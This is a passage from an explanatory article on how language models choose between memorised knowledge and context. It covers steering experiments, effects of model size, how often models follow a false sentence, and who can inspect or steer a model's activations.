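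Steering had a similar effect in most of Lou and colleagues' tests on larger models, but other results may not carry over. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models generally relied more on memory, and that the usual link between a country's fame and reliance on memory disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The tuned models that Pandere and colleagues studied usually rejected a single false sentence, while four of the five recent models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed one at least 96% of the time.

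Those recent models also changed their answers when an instruction named a different source, as they would if they had an internal switch. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a single direction controls which source they use. The developers of GPT-5.5 or Claude could look for such a direction because they can see the activations, which outsiders can't. The hospital robot's developers could have tried steering, because they ran an open model on their own hardware. The Linden's owner rents a model over the internet and can change only the prompt.
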